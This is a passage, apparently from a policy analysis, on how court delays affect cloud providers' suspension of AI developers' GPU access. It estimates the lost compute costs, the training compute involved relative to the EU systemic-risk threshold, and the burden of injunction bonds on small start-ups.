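The main difficulty is how long courts take. A court decided Parler's request in ten days, which is quick. If a provider mistakenly suspended a customer with 24,000 H100s, the customer would lose ten days of computing, worth about $13.5 million at the one-year contract price of March 2026. But if the suspension was justified and a judge restored access during those ten days, the customer could perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40% of peak speed, which is about 80% of the European threshold for models with systemic risk.

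If the provider rents the chips to someone else while the court deliberates, the customer may win its case and have no chips to return to. If the provider keeps them free, it loses the $13.5 million. American courts can make a customer put up money to cover such losses before ordering a provider to do anything. A large AI developer could afford that, but the start-up with 256 H100s would have to put up about $170,000 at October's rental price, in addition to its lawyers' fees, to protect a contract worth $1.5 million.
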